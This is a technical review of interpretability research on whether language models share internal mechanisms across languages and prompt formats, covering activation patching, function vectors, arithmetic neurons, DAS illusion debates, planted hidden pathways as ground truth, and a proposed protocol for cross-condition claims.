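The researchers had extracted their function vectors by patching within one format at a time, and worried that this favoured heads tied to a format. They therefore repeated the search across formats in Llama 3.1 70B, inserting each head's average output from intact prompts in one format into prompts with scrambled examples in another. The table gives the largest rise in the probability of the correct answer that any single head produced, and how many of the five strongest heads were also among the five standard function-vector heads.

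| Source format | Base format | Largest effect | Heads in common, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended French | Open-ended English | 0.41 | 4 |
| Open-ended English | Open-ended French | 0.22 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended English | 0.23 | 3 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended French | 0.12 | 4 |
| Open-ended English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| Open-ended French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

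Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function-vector heads are the main cause of task performance in every format, even though the heads' output depends on the format. The top four rows support this. The last two don't, because the best head raised the probability of the right answer by only one or two percentage points. The overlap in heads is very unlikely to be chance, since two random sets of five from this model's 5,120 heads would almost never share any. But it shows only that the same heads ranked highest, and in these two rows even the highest-ranked heads had almost no effect.

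At least three things could explain the failure. Multiple choice may depend on a separate mechanism, such as one that compares the listed options and finds the matching letter. Six heads were among the ten most important only in multiple-choice prompts, which fits this explanation. The swap may also cause the shift that sceptics worry about. An activation from an open-ended prompt may carry a signal to answer with a word, which could put a multiple-choice run in a state the model can't use. Or no single head may have much effect in multiple choice, even when the activation comes from another multiple-choice prompt. We can't rule this out because the table has no within-format figures.

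Swaps in the reverse direction make completely separate codes less likely. An activation from a multiple-choice prompt raised the probability of the right English word by 0.23 in an open-ended run, so it must contain something that run can use. This also fits the idea that near-orthogonal vectors can share a small concept component, though the effect could come through a hidden pathway. Swaps between two multiple-choice prompts would provide the missing ceiling. It would also help to record the model's answer after a failed swap, because a word instead of a letter would suggest that the activation carries a signal about the output format.

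### What the vectors carry with them

A function vector can carry information besides the task into a new prompt. Opiełka and colleagues tested this with prompts that contain two competing tasks. One prompt gave three examples of English opposites, then two translations from English into French, and ended with "salty". Llama 3.1 70B assigned a probability of 49 per cent to the beginning of the French translation and 2 per cent to "sweet". The team then added a vector for opposites, taken from a different set of prompts. The table shows the next tokens whose probability rose most.

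| Format that the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su" and "dou", +31 and +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

"Su" and "dou" begin French words for sweet, and the bracket begins an answer such as "(d)". So the function vector from French prompts carries both the idea of an opposite and a push towards French, while the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly carries the answer format. But the push may not be specific to French. Function vectors from Spanish prompts made French translations almost as likely as vectors from French prompts did, and French was the only foreign language in the test prompts. In the two smaller models, the push towards French was negligible.

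The researchers also multiplied the vectors before adding them, by 10 in three of the models and 15 in the fourth. They chose the values that worked best on average across formats, using the prompts about opposites. Scaling magnifies everything in a vector, including information about the format. This may be why a vector from multiple-choice prompts produced a bracket here, while a single head's unscaled output helped the model find the right word in the patching experiment. The two experiments also used different prompts and numbers of heads, which could also explain the difference.

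Concept vectors passed a harder test. The team changed the prompts to use Spanish opposites and Spanish-to-English translations, then added a concept vector taken from English prompts. The vector made the Spanish opposite more likely, not the English one, so the concept came from the source prompts and the language from the base prompt.

But concept vectors did almost nothing in bare prompts, and the heads that produce them had little effect in the patching experiments. The vectors seem able to strengthen a task the prompt already suggests, but not to start one. Opiełka and colleagues propose that the concept-vector heads might detect the concept while function-vector heads carry out the task, or that they might be a backup the model rarely needs. Either way, finding a code that is the same in every format doesn't prove the model relies on it to produce its answers.

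### Instructions and examples

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* reaches a more positive conclusion about sharing between formats. Across 17 tasks, it compares prompts that describe a task ("The capital city of Japan is") with prompts that give examples ("Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Its main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The researchers looked for heads whose output describes the task. They converted each head's output into a ranking of the words it would favour if the model sent it straight to the last step. When the task was about capitals, the same head in layer 16 favoured "cities" and similar words for both instructions and examples. When the task was to name the company behind a product, this head favoured "companies". A head counted as a lexical task head for a task and format if one of its top ten words was on a prepared list in at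 least 10 per cent of prompts. On average, 73 per cent of a task's lexical task heads were the same for instructions and examples.

The overlap alone would be weak evidence, because the cut-off is low and the method selects heads because they favour the same words. The researchers therefore also used patching. They averaged each head's output over many instruction prompts, multiplied the averages by a constant, and put them into a prompt that contained only "Japan:". They did the same with averages from example prompts. Both sets of averages raised accuracy by similar amounts, between 10 and 90 per cent of full performance depending on the task. As with function vectors, the averages cover many countries, so they can't supply the answer "Tokyo".

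The main control used the same heads but took the averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency. These averages did not make the model name capitals. This shows that not every strong signal from these heads is enough, and suggests that each signal is specific to its task. The control is stricter than using random vectors, because the two tasks share many heads and use the same countries.

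The experiment put each signal into a bare prompt rather than moving activations directly from an instruction prompt into an example prompt, so it shows that the model can use either signal in a third setting. Two different vectors could have similar effects there, though this is less likely because both favour the same words. The effect also depends on how much the signal is scaled. In an additional experiment, the team put the signal from "Python" heads into prompts that asked for JavaScript code. A moderate multiple made the model write Python 90 per cent of the time, but a larger one made it repeat the word "Python".

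This study also suggests why wording affects accuracy so much. Prompts that the model answered correctly tended to activate more of the shared heads, and activate them more strongly, than prompts it answered incorrectly. Replacing the heads' outputs in failed prompts with scaled-up averages from successful ones fixed some of the failures. The model may therefore use the same heads for both kinds of prompt, but activate them more weakly when it fails.

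These results don't necessarily contradict those of Opiełka and colleagues, because the two studies looked at different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the lexical task heads were largely separate from the 20 strongest function-vector heads. A model could therefore have both a task signal that instructions and examples share and function vectors that depend on the format. Like concept-vector heads, lexical task heads are stable across formats, but neither study tested whether they are the same heads. They also differ in bare prompts, where lexical task heads can start a task but concept vectors can't.

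The formats differ too, since instructions and examples call for a word and multiple choice calls for a letter. Opiełka and colleagues' swaps worked well when the answer stayed a word and only the language changed. All their failures were swaps into multiple choice, which the other study didn't examine. Both sets of results fit the explanation that formats with similar answers share much of the task representation, while multiple choice adds steps of its own.

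### Symbols, word problems and code

The same arithmetic problem can be written in formats that look very different. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) wrote each problem as an equation, a short Python snippet and a word problem. They studied three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the results given here are for Llama-3-8B. Each number from 0 to 999 is a single token in these models, so each answer is one token.

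Nikankin and colleagues had found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern. For 36 + 47, one neuron might favour answers between 80 and 90 and another might favour answers that end in 3, so together they favour 83. Naganna and colleagues studied the MLP neurons at the last token in the upper half of the model, from layer 16. They ranked these neurons by their effect on the answer, separately for each format, and kept those that ranked highly in all three. For addition, this gave 784 neurons, about 50 in each layer.

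The team tested whether these neurons matter by replacing activations with averages over many problems. Replacing only the shared neurons quickly lowered performance in all three formats, while replacing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Replacing only the other neurons in those layers preserved nearly all performance in addition and subtraction, provided the shared set was large enough. Both tests left the attention heads and the first 16 layers intact.

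For the cross-condition swaps, the researchers chose problems that the model solved in one format and failed in another. Llama-3-8B, for example, gets about a quarter of multiplication problems wrong as equations but only 3 per cent wrong as code. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed run on the same numbers. Swaps from code or word problems into equations repaired more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. In division, swaps from word problems repaired about 90 per cent, but swaps from code were less consistent and repaired fewer failures as the set of neurons grew. Copying the same number of random neurons repaired almost no failures.

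Naganna and colleagues infer that the model uses one circuit for all three formats and fails in some because the circuit is in the wrong state. This claim resembles the explanation of weak task heads, but the swap supports it much less well.

### Whether the swap delivered the answer

The source and base contain the same numbers and operation, so they have the same right answer. If the copied neurons already hold "83", the failed run can output 83 without calculating anything. The team's measurements make it likely that the neurons do hold the answer. The researchers trained a probe to read the answer from the residual stream at the last token, and in Llama-3-8B its accuracy passed 50% at layer 19 in all three formats. The swap covered layers 16 to 31, so 13 of its 16 layers were at or after layer 19.

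The way MLPs work makes it easy for an answer to cross over. A neuron's activation can change from run to run, but the vector that it adds to the residual stream always has the same direction, which the model's weights determine. Write *H_i* for the activation of neuron *i*, *V_i* for its output vector and *u_r* for the vector that the model uses to score the answer *r*. Ignoring a final rescaling, the copied set *S* directly adds

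$$\sum_{i \in S} H_i^{\text{source}}\, (V_i \cdot u_r)$$

to the score of *r*. Nothing in this sum comes from the base run. If the neurons favoured 83 in the code run, they will favour 83 by the same amount in the equation run, whether or not equations normally use them. Random neurons would fail this test simply because they don't favour the answer.

Naganna and colleagues also labelled each shared neuron by the patterns it responds to, allowing more than one label. Of the labels for addition in equations, about 79 per cent concerned the result, such as its range or final digits, and the rest concerned the numbers being added. Of the neurons for addition, 54 per cent had identical labels in all three formats, compared with about 5 per cent when the team shuffled the labels to estimate chance. This is good evidence that the formats share neurons for expressing a result, but they could still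 reach that result in different ways.

A mismatched source would help to test this. The study's method section describes such a control, using activations from a problem with different numbers, but the results text and figure captions cover only matched sources and random neurons. The missing result matters, but a low repair rate would not be enough, because the study counts how many answers become correct, and a source with a different answer would rarely make the base's answer correct under any hypothesis. The useful measurement is which number the model gives instead.

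Suppose the base prompt is a word problem that requires 5 + 3, and the source prompt is code for 9 − 2. We can then predict the answer that swapping each part of the calculation should produce.

| What crosses over | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the calculation uses | 8 |
| The operation only | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| The numbers only | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| The operation and the numbers, or the finished result | 7 |

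Answers of 2 or 11 would show that the two formats represent part of the problem in the same way and that the base run used that representation in a calculation. An answer of 7 could mean that the swap copied over a finished result. If the source prompt poses the same problem as the base prompt, the operation, the numbers and the result all lead to the same answer, so a correct answer can't show which of them the swap transferred.

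The knockout results are stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than the swaps, because they show that each format depends on the shared neurons in its own successful runs. But the knockouts cover only the upper half of the model and leave out the attention heads, so they provide little evidence about how the numbers and the operation reach the last token. Naganna and colleagues acknowledge other researchers' finding that the attention heads that bring numbers to the last token in simple equations were not enough for word problems or code. Some of the shared neurons may also serve any task with a numerical answer. Running the same knockouts on a question about a historical date would help show how many of them are specific to arithmetic.

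### An answer that neither prompt has

*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that follows the second row of the table. The researchers studied whether models that answer a word problem immediately, without writing out the steps, work out which operation is needed before they calculate. They mainly used problems with one or two operations.

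They began with within-condition swaps in Llama-3 8B. To find where the model represents the operation, they paired problems with the same numbers and different verbs, such as "buys" for addition and "eats" for subtraction. To find where it calculates, they paired problems with the same operation and different numbers. At the last token, the results formed a sequence:

| Layers | What happens at the last token |
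|---|---|
| 13–14 | Attention heads bring in the operation |
| 15–16 | Attention heads bring in the numbers |
| 18 onwards | MLPs calculate the answer |

Then they swapped activations from a source problem with letters, whose answer was an expression such as *x* − *y*, into a base word problem that required 5 + 3. Swapping at one of the layers that carry the operation changed the model's answer from 8 to 2. Neither prompt alone would have given 2, because the source contains no numbers and the base requires addition. The subtraction must have come from the source and the 5 and 3 from the base. They made the swap several layers before the model calculates, so it could not have carried over a finished result.

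This is much better evidence of a shared code than a repaired answer, even though the effect is less striking than a 97 per cent repair rate. The strength of the evidence still depends on how often the swap works. Cheng and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of particular tokens after each swap, and a higher probability for "2" is a weaker result than "2" becoming the model's first choice. Because there are only four operations, a disrupted model could also pick the predicted one by chance fairly easily, so swaps between several pairs of operations would be more convincing than swaps between one pair.

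The experiment also covers a smaller change of format than the one from code to equations, since both prompts are English word problems that differ only in their numbers or letters. Its result suggests that the model stores "subtract" in the same way for both. But Python code has a minus sign where the story has a verb, and the model may represent that sign differently at first. Copying activations at layers 13 and 14 from a code prompt into a word problem would test whether the model also represents the operation in the same way across those formats. In Llama-3-8B, these layers come before the neurons that Naganna and colleagues examined, so the test would cover the part of the calculation that their swaps left out.

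## Whether a successful swap used the model's normal route

A swap can produce the predicted output through a hidden pathway that ordinary prompts never activate. The toy models discussed earlier had such a pathway because their equations included one. Researchers disagree about how often real models have these pathways and how often a method like DAS finds them.

### Combining two useless directions

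For a swap along a direction to change the output, the source and base must differ along that direction, and later layers must respond to movement along it. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda show that a direction can get these two properties from two unrelated parts. For grammatical number, their construction works like this:

1. Take a disconnected direction *d*. Singular and plural sentences differ along it, but no later component reads it.
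2. Take a dormant direction *m*, at right angles to *d*. Later components would respond to it, but it has the same value in every ordinary sentence.
3. Combine them into one direction of length one, *v* = (*d* + *m*)/√2.
4. Swap along *v* from a plural sentence into a singular one.

If the two sentences differ by *g* along *d* and by nothing along *m*, they differ by *g*/√2 along *v*. The swap therefore adds

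$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = \frac{g}{2}\,d + \frac{g}{2}\,m$$

Only the second term affects later layers, so the verb becomes plural. Swapping along either direction alone has no effect, because later layers don't use *d* and the value along *m* is the same in both prompts.

The team's smallest example is a network that copies its input. For an input *x*, its three hidden units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. The signal travels through *h*₃, while *h*₁ is disconnected from the output and *h*₂ is dormant. Swapping along an equal combination of *h*₁ and *h*₂ from a source of 5 into a base of 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the correct output for the source, although *h*₃ still holds 1.

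Real MLPs have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons that write to a residual stream of only 768 numbers, so activity along at least 2,304 independent directions cancels out before it reaches the stream. Makelov's team looked for a false success in the layer 8 MLP on the indirect object identification task, where the variable was which of the two names came first. Earlier research had found that this MLP contributes little to the task, so a successful swap there would be suspicious.

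One experiment measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100 per cent means the swap removed the preference on average. The experiment then repeated the swap with only the connected part of the learned direction. In the MLP, that is the part that reaches the residual stream. In the residual stream, it is the part read by the three attention heads that copy the name.

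| Site | Whole activation | Direction found by DAS | Its connected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 8 | −8% | 47% | 14% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 124% | 141% | 128% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the part that no later computation uses. Replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices still produced a direction with an even stronger effect. Since such a direction exists even in a random MLP, finding one in the trained MLP is not evidence of what it learned.

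They expect such directions in any MLP that sits between two components that pass a variable through the residual stream, and they recommend searching in the stream itself. A dormant route around the real signal is less likely there, because everything the model computes at a token position has to pass through the stream. Boguraev and colleagues used the residual stream for their directions across languages, so this problem is less likely to affect their results.

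### The reply from the developers of DAS

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to calling these directions illusions. Activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that represents a variable faithfully will often have a disconnected part. In their view, the directions show how the network represents information, even if the route is unexpected.

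They illustrate this with the copying network. When they kept only the connected part of *h*₃, the unit that carries the signal, only 20 per cent of the original effect remained. The test therefore rejects a direction that Makelov's team regards as genuine.

This result depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the connected part at its reduced length, whereas a swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length one. If we rescale to length one, the connected part of *h*₃ has the full effect, but so does the connected part of the false direction. Without rescaling, the false direction keeps 40 per cent of the effect, more than the genuine one. The test can't separate the two in a network with a single output, where only one direction matters, so the example is weak evidence about GPT-2, whose MLPs output 768 numbers.

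The objections to the experiments are stronger. Swapping along the direction in the MLP changed the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, and Wu and colleagues read this as a failed search for a direction. They repeated the experiment and also got about 4 per cent in the MLP and 70 per cent in the residual stream. They also argue that the percentage reduction in preference can be misleading. If a swap lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov's team had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so three that each remove half the preference would together change it.

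The same dispute arises over a second experiment, in which Makelov's team changed the facts a model gave, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They trained a separate direction on each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, and many directions may do that. Wu and colleagues argue that researchers should train on many examples and test on new ones.

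The two sides largely agree on the measurements. They disagree on whether a direction that depends on its disconnected part can explain the model's behaviour, and on how often a properly trained search finds such a direction. Makelov's team concedes that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, and that researchers have no definition of the "true" mechanism that would settle such cases.

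### Planting hidden pathways in real models

In September 2026, Liu and Chen addressed the lack of ground truth by planting hidden pathways in four models: GPT-2 small, two Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B. They could then turn the pathways off and see which successful swaps depended on them.

Each planted unit reads the input *x* to a later MLP at the last token and computes

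$$a = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b)$$

Here *u* is a fixed direction, and the threshold *b* is slightly above the largest value of *u* · *x* on any of the test prompts, so the unit is inactive on those prompts and doesn't change the model's answers. An intervention that pushes *u* · *x* above *b* activates the unit. Half of the 24 units in each setup used directions in which ordinary activations vary a lot, so an oversized intervention could activate them. The other half used directions in which ordinary activations barely vary.

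Liu and Chen sent the signal from these units to four kinds of destination.

| Pathway | Where its signal goes |
|---|---|
| Silent | New units that write straight towards the output |
| Hijack | One existing neuron with a strong effect on the answer |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each kept within its ordinary range |

The in-range pathway is the hardest to detect because every neuron has a normal value and only the combination is unusual.

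The experiments used two tasks, verb agreement and a choice between "he" and "she" after texts like "The king from Paris said that". The researchers ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 setups, including swaps of whole activations, differences between averages, and several versions of DAS. They counted a successful intervention as using the wrong mechanism if turning off the planted pathways reversed the answer.

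All the prompts were short English templates, and each base prompt differed from its source prompt in one variable. None of the swaps crossed languages or prompt formats, so the percentages below aren't error rates for French-to-English swaps.

### Distance from ordinary activations

If hidden pathways respond to unusual states, measuring how far an intervention moved the activation might reveal them. Liu and Chen tested this on successful interventions only, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

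On the gender task, the distance to the nearest ordinary activation and the distance from the flat region around it scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, for all four kinds of pathway. Neither scored above 0.62 on any task. Successful swaps that used the wrong mechanism were often closer to ordinary activations than genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can turn a small, typical-looking change into a success, while the genuine mechanism often needs a larger change.

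The more elaborate check proposed by Grant and colleagues scored between 0.23 and 0.87, and was below chance for most in-range pathways. The size of the shift is still useful for describing an intervention, but a small shift doesn't show that a successful swap used the model's normal route.

### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the swap. For each answer, they record the range of values that every neuron in the later MLPs takes at the last token in ordinary runs with that answer. They then repeat the swap while forcing those neurons to stay within their ranges. With *D* for the score of the chosen answer minus that of the other answer, the test measures

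$$\frac{\max(0,\; D - D_{\text{clamped}})}{\text{typical size of } D \text{ in ordinary runs}}$$

They call this the hidden-pathway contribution. In the earlier side-route model, inserting the French plural gives *D* = +1 for "are". English sentences never activate the hidden term, so clamping holds it at zero and *D* falls to −1. Dividing this drop of 2 by the typical size of *D* in English, which is also 2, gives a contribution of 1, so the hidden term's effect is as large as a normal preference.

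This test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model for the silent, hijack and distributed pathways. Much of that success comes from the design, because these pathways push individual neurons outside their ranges, which the test detects, and clamping a silent unit to zero is nearly the same as turning the pathway off.

Liu and Chen also tried a version that first replaces each layer's activation with the nearest point in the region occupied by similar ordinary activations, then clamps it. These in-range pathways are the more informative test.

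| Model | Gender, clamping only | Gender, both steps | Agreement, clamping only | Agreement, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The extra step helped in the three larger models, but no test was reliable for Qwen on the gender task. The method also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it misses pathways that run through attention heads or other token positions. Later components may compensate for the clamping, which would make the measured loss inaccurate.

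To use this test for a French-to-English swap, a researcher would have to take the ranges only from English sentences that continue with "are". If the ranges also covered French sentences, a route that only French normally uses would look ordinary.

### What DAS finds when a shortcut exists

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that already contained the pathways. The table shows the share of DAS's successes in which a planted pathway supplied more than half of the model's preference for the answer. The ranges cover the silent, hijack and distributed pathways.

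| Model | Gender | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On the gender task, gradient descent found the planted shortcut much more often than the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen think agreement was less affected in GPT-2 because the natural signal for it is strong. DAS used in-range pathways much less often, in 6 to 25 per cent of its successes on gender. The planted pathways were deliberately strong, with an activation one standard deviation above the threshold moving the score difference by about 3. The figures therefore describe what DAS does when a strong shortcut is available and don't measure how often such shortcuts occur.

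Learning a direction on the original model, before planting the pathways, did not fully prevent the problem. When the researchers scaled swaps along that direction by 0.2 to 4 times, 31 to 77 per cent of the successful gender swaps worked mainly through the three more visible kinds of pathway. This is another reason to report cross-condition swaps at their natural size.

They also excluded the 32 directions in which activations at the site vary most, along with the direction DAS had learned on the original model, so that DAS had to search where the real signal was mostly absent. On the gender task, this restricted DAS still succeeded on 8 to 26 per cent of examples with the more visible planted pathways, and at least 76 per cent of those successes ran mainly through a planted pathway.

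In experiments on GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a training penalty for pushing later MLP layers away from their ordinary activations. On the gender task, this reduced the share of successes that relied on the more visible pathways from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, though the success rate also fell, from 94–98 to 87–89 per cent. The penalty did not fix the restricted search, where at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes still relied on those pathways. Nobody has yet tested the penalty on a larger model or a change of language.

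### Models without planted pathways

The clamping test can also be run on the original models to get a first estimate of how common the problem is. Liu and Chen flagged a success if its hidden-pathway contribution was greater than 1. For ordinary swaps, mean differences and DAS, they flagged at most 0.8 per cent of successes in GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, and none in Qwen.

Restricted DAS in Qwen was the exception. When it had to avoid only the top one or four directions and the original DAS direction, about 30 per cent of its successes on verb agreement were flagged (49 of 154 and 47 of 155). All the flagged swaps were at the last token in layer 20 of 28. Liu and Chen call them candidates, because without a planted pathway they can't confirm that the model never uses that route. In Pythia-6.9B, none of restricted DAS's 2,232 successes over three tasks was flagged when one direction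 was excluded.

The 0.8 per cent figure does not rule out wrong-mechanism successes, because the cut-off can miss those that use in-range pathways. In models with planted pathways, it caught 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes through the more visible kinds of pathway, but at most 2.6 per cent of those through in-range ones. So ordinary interventions on these two tasks rarely seem to push single neurons outside their usual ranges, but they could still rely on unusual combinations of activations.

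### When any network matches any algorithm

DAS assumes that a variable lies along straight directions in an activation. Some variables may not, so a natural improvement would be to let the search use curved ones. A researcher would apply a reversible nonlinear function to the activation, swap some of the resulting numbers with those from another prompt, then undo the function and let the model finish its computation.

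Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test empty. If the function can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. Their proof makes four further assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be counted, as texts can;
- every layer gives different inputs different activations;
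- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each variable.

Roughly, if every sentence has its own activation, a complicated enough function can identify both sentences, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. The function then performs the computation that the test was meant to detect in the network.

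Sutter and colleagues found this problem in practice when they trained reversible neural networks as the functions and tested Pythia models on indirect object identification. The algorithm determines the order of the names, then chooses one. Even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task, swaps matched the algorithm every time. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer function gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear directions came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model.

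They also repeated the small-network experiment in which Geiger and colleagues had seen a variable fade from layer to layer. IIA again fell sharply by the third layer when they used straight directions, but it was nearly perfect in all three layers when they used the flexible functions. The variable's apparent location therefore depended on the kind of function they allowed.

Using a separate flexible function for each language would weaken a claim of a shared mechanism in the same way. A researcher could match both the English and French runs to one agreement program, whatever the model did in each language.

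The proof only shows that a suitable function exists, not that a researcher could learn one from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as extreme overfitting, but their experiments show that learning such a function is sometimes feasible.

### Straight directions and higher floors

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) respond directly to this result in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a study of how models keep different contexts apart. The text "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green" gives the cup a different colour in each context. The researchers looked for a subspace that determines which colour the model reports, and tested whether the same subspace works for beliefs, memories, films and hypothetical situations.

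Their first safeguard is to allow only linear directions, which rules out the functions that Sutter and colleagues used. A linear search would miss any shared mechanism that the model encodes nonlinearly. The safeguard is also not sufficient, because Liu and Chen's planted pathways were found with linear directions too.

The second safeguard is to measure how often a swap succeeds without a learned mechanism. In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping along a random direction produced the source's colour in 58.3 per cent of cases. Swapping along the difference between the two contexts' average activations did no better. Steele and colleagues attribute this to leakage, in which a full-strength swap carries some of the colour along almost any direction.

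| Swap | Source's colour reported |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58.3% |
| One direction, difference between averages | 58.3% |
| One direction, DAS | 88.3% |
| Two directions, DAS | 96.7% |
| Four directions, DAS | 100% |

One DAS direction covers 72 per cent of the distance from the random baseline to perfect control. Without that baseline, its score of 88 per cent would look like nearly complete control.

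For the third safeguard, they trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one kind of context and applied it unchanged to the others. They scored transfer on a scale from 0 (the random floor) to 1 (the ceiling within the original context), and decided beforehand that 0.7 would count as evidence of a shared mechanism. Average transfer was 0.73 in Qwen, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. Only Pythia passed clearly, because the range over three training runs extended below 0.7 in Qwen and Falcon3.

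The Qwen result has a further weakness, because the swapped subspace may have carried the colour to report instead of a marker for the context. The team swapped activations at layer 34 of 36, after the heads in layers 31 to 33 that they found writing the colour towards the output. The Pythia result has the same weakness, because the team swapped at layer 19 of 32, after most of the writing heads, which were in layers 16 to 20. Falcon3 was the only model where the swap clearly came before the writing heads (the swap was at layer 13 of 22 and the heads were in layers 19 to 21), and it had the lowest transfer of the three. All the prompts were in English, and the study tested a change of context but not a change of language or answer format.

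### Freezing the subspace before changing condition

The frozen subspace is the strongest of these safeguards for a shared-mechanism claim, because DAS does not fit it to French. A direction that worked in English by accident should do no better in French than a random direction, unless the same accident occurs in French.

That exception matters because the later layers have the same weights in both languages, so a dormant direction that can produce a plural verb in an English run may well do so in a French one. The false direction then transfers if French plurals also differ from singulars along the disconnected part. This is plausible whenever some part of the model's activations represents number similarly in both languages, even if the model doesn't use that part.

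Adding one unit to the copying network is enough to show this. Let *x* be −1 for singular and +1 for plural. An English sentence sets the hidden units to (*x*, 0, *x*, 0) and a French one sets them to (*x*, 0, 0, *x*). The output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃ + *h*₄, and a positive value means a plural verb. English relies on *h*₃ and French on *h*₄, so the two languages have separate mechanisms. DAS trained on English could return *h*₃ or the false combination of *h*₁ and *h*₂, because both work perfectly on English sentences. The table shows the output when the source is plural and the base is singular.

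| Swap | Along *h*₃ | Along *h*₁ and *h*₂ combined |
|---|---|---|
| English into English | +1 | +1 |
| French into French | −1 | +1 |
| French into English | 0 | +1 |
| English into English, with *h*₂ held at its ordinary value | +1 | −1 |

The false direction passes every swap test, including the direct one from French into English, while the real English direction correctly fails to transfer. Only the test in the last row reveals the problem, because it blocks a unit that ordinary sentences never activate. A pathway common to both conditions can therefore pass a frozen test, so the later layers must be checked as well.

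### A protocol for cross-condition claims

These steps are for a researcher who wants to claim that a model uses the same mechanism for number in English and French, or in two prompt formats.

1. Choose a site in the residual stream, in a layer before the model has settled on a verb, and write down the expected next word for each swap. Decide in advance what level of transfer will count as success.
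2. Learn a small linear subspace from English pairs only. Test it on English sentences with new nouns and templates, and choose the layer and the number of directions without looking at French results.
3. Freeze the subspace. Test it on swaps within French, then between French and English in both directions, without scaling the change.
4. Run the same swaps with random subspaces of the same size, with a source that has the same number as the base, and with an English direction learned for an unrelated variable. Report these floors beside the ceilings from swaps within each language.
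5. Repeat the successful cross-language swaps while clamping the later layers to their ranges in ordinary runs in the base language with the same answer. Clamp combinations of neurons where possible, as well as single ones. If much of the effect disappears, treat the swap as evidence that the vector can control the verb, and look for another route.
6. Remove the subspace's contribution from ordinary English and French runs, for example by replacing it with its average, and check that agreement gets worse in both while an unrelated task does not. A direction that ordinary sentences don't use should fail this test.
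7. Publish results for each sentence type and each pair of languages, including failures. Limit the claim to the site, the variable and the sentences that passed.
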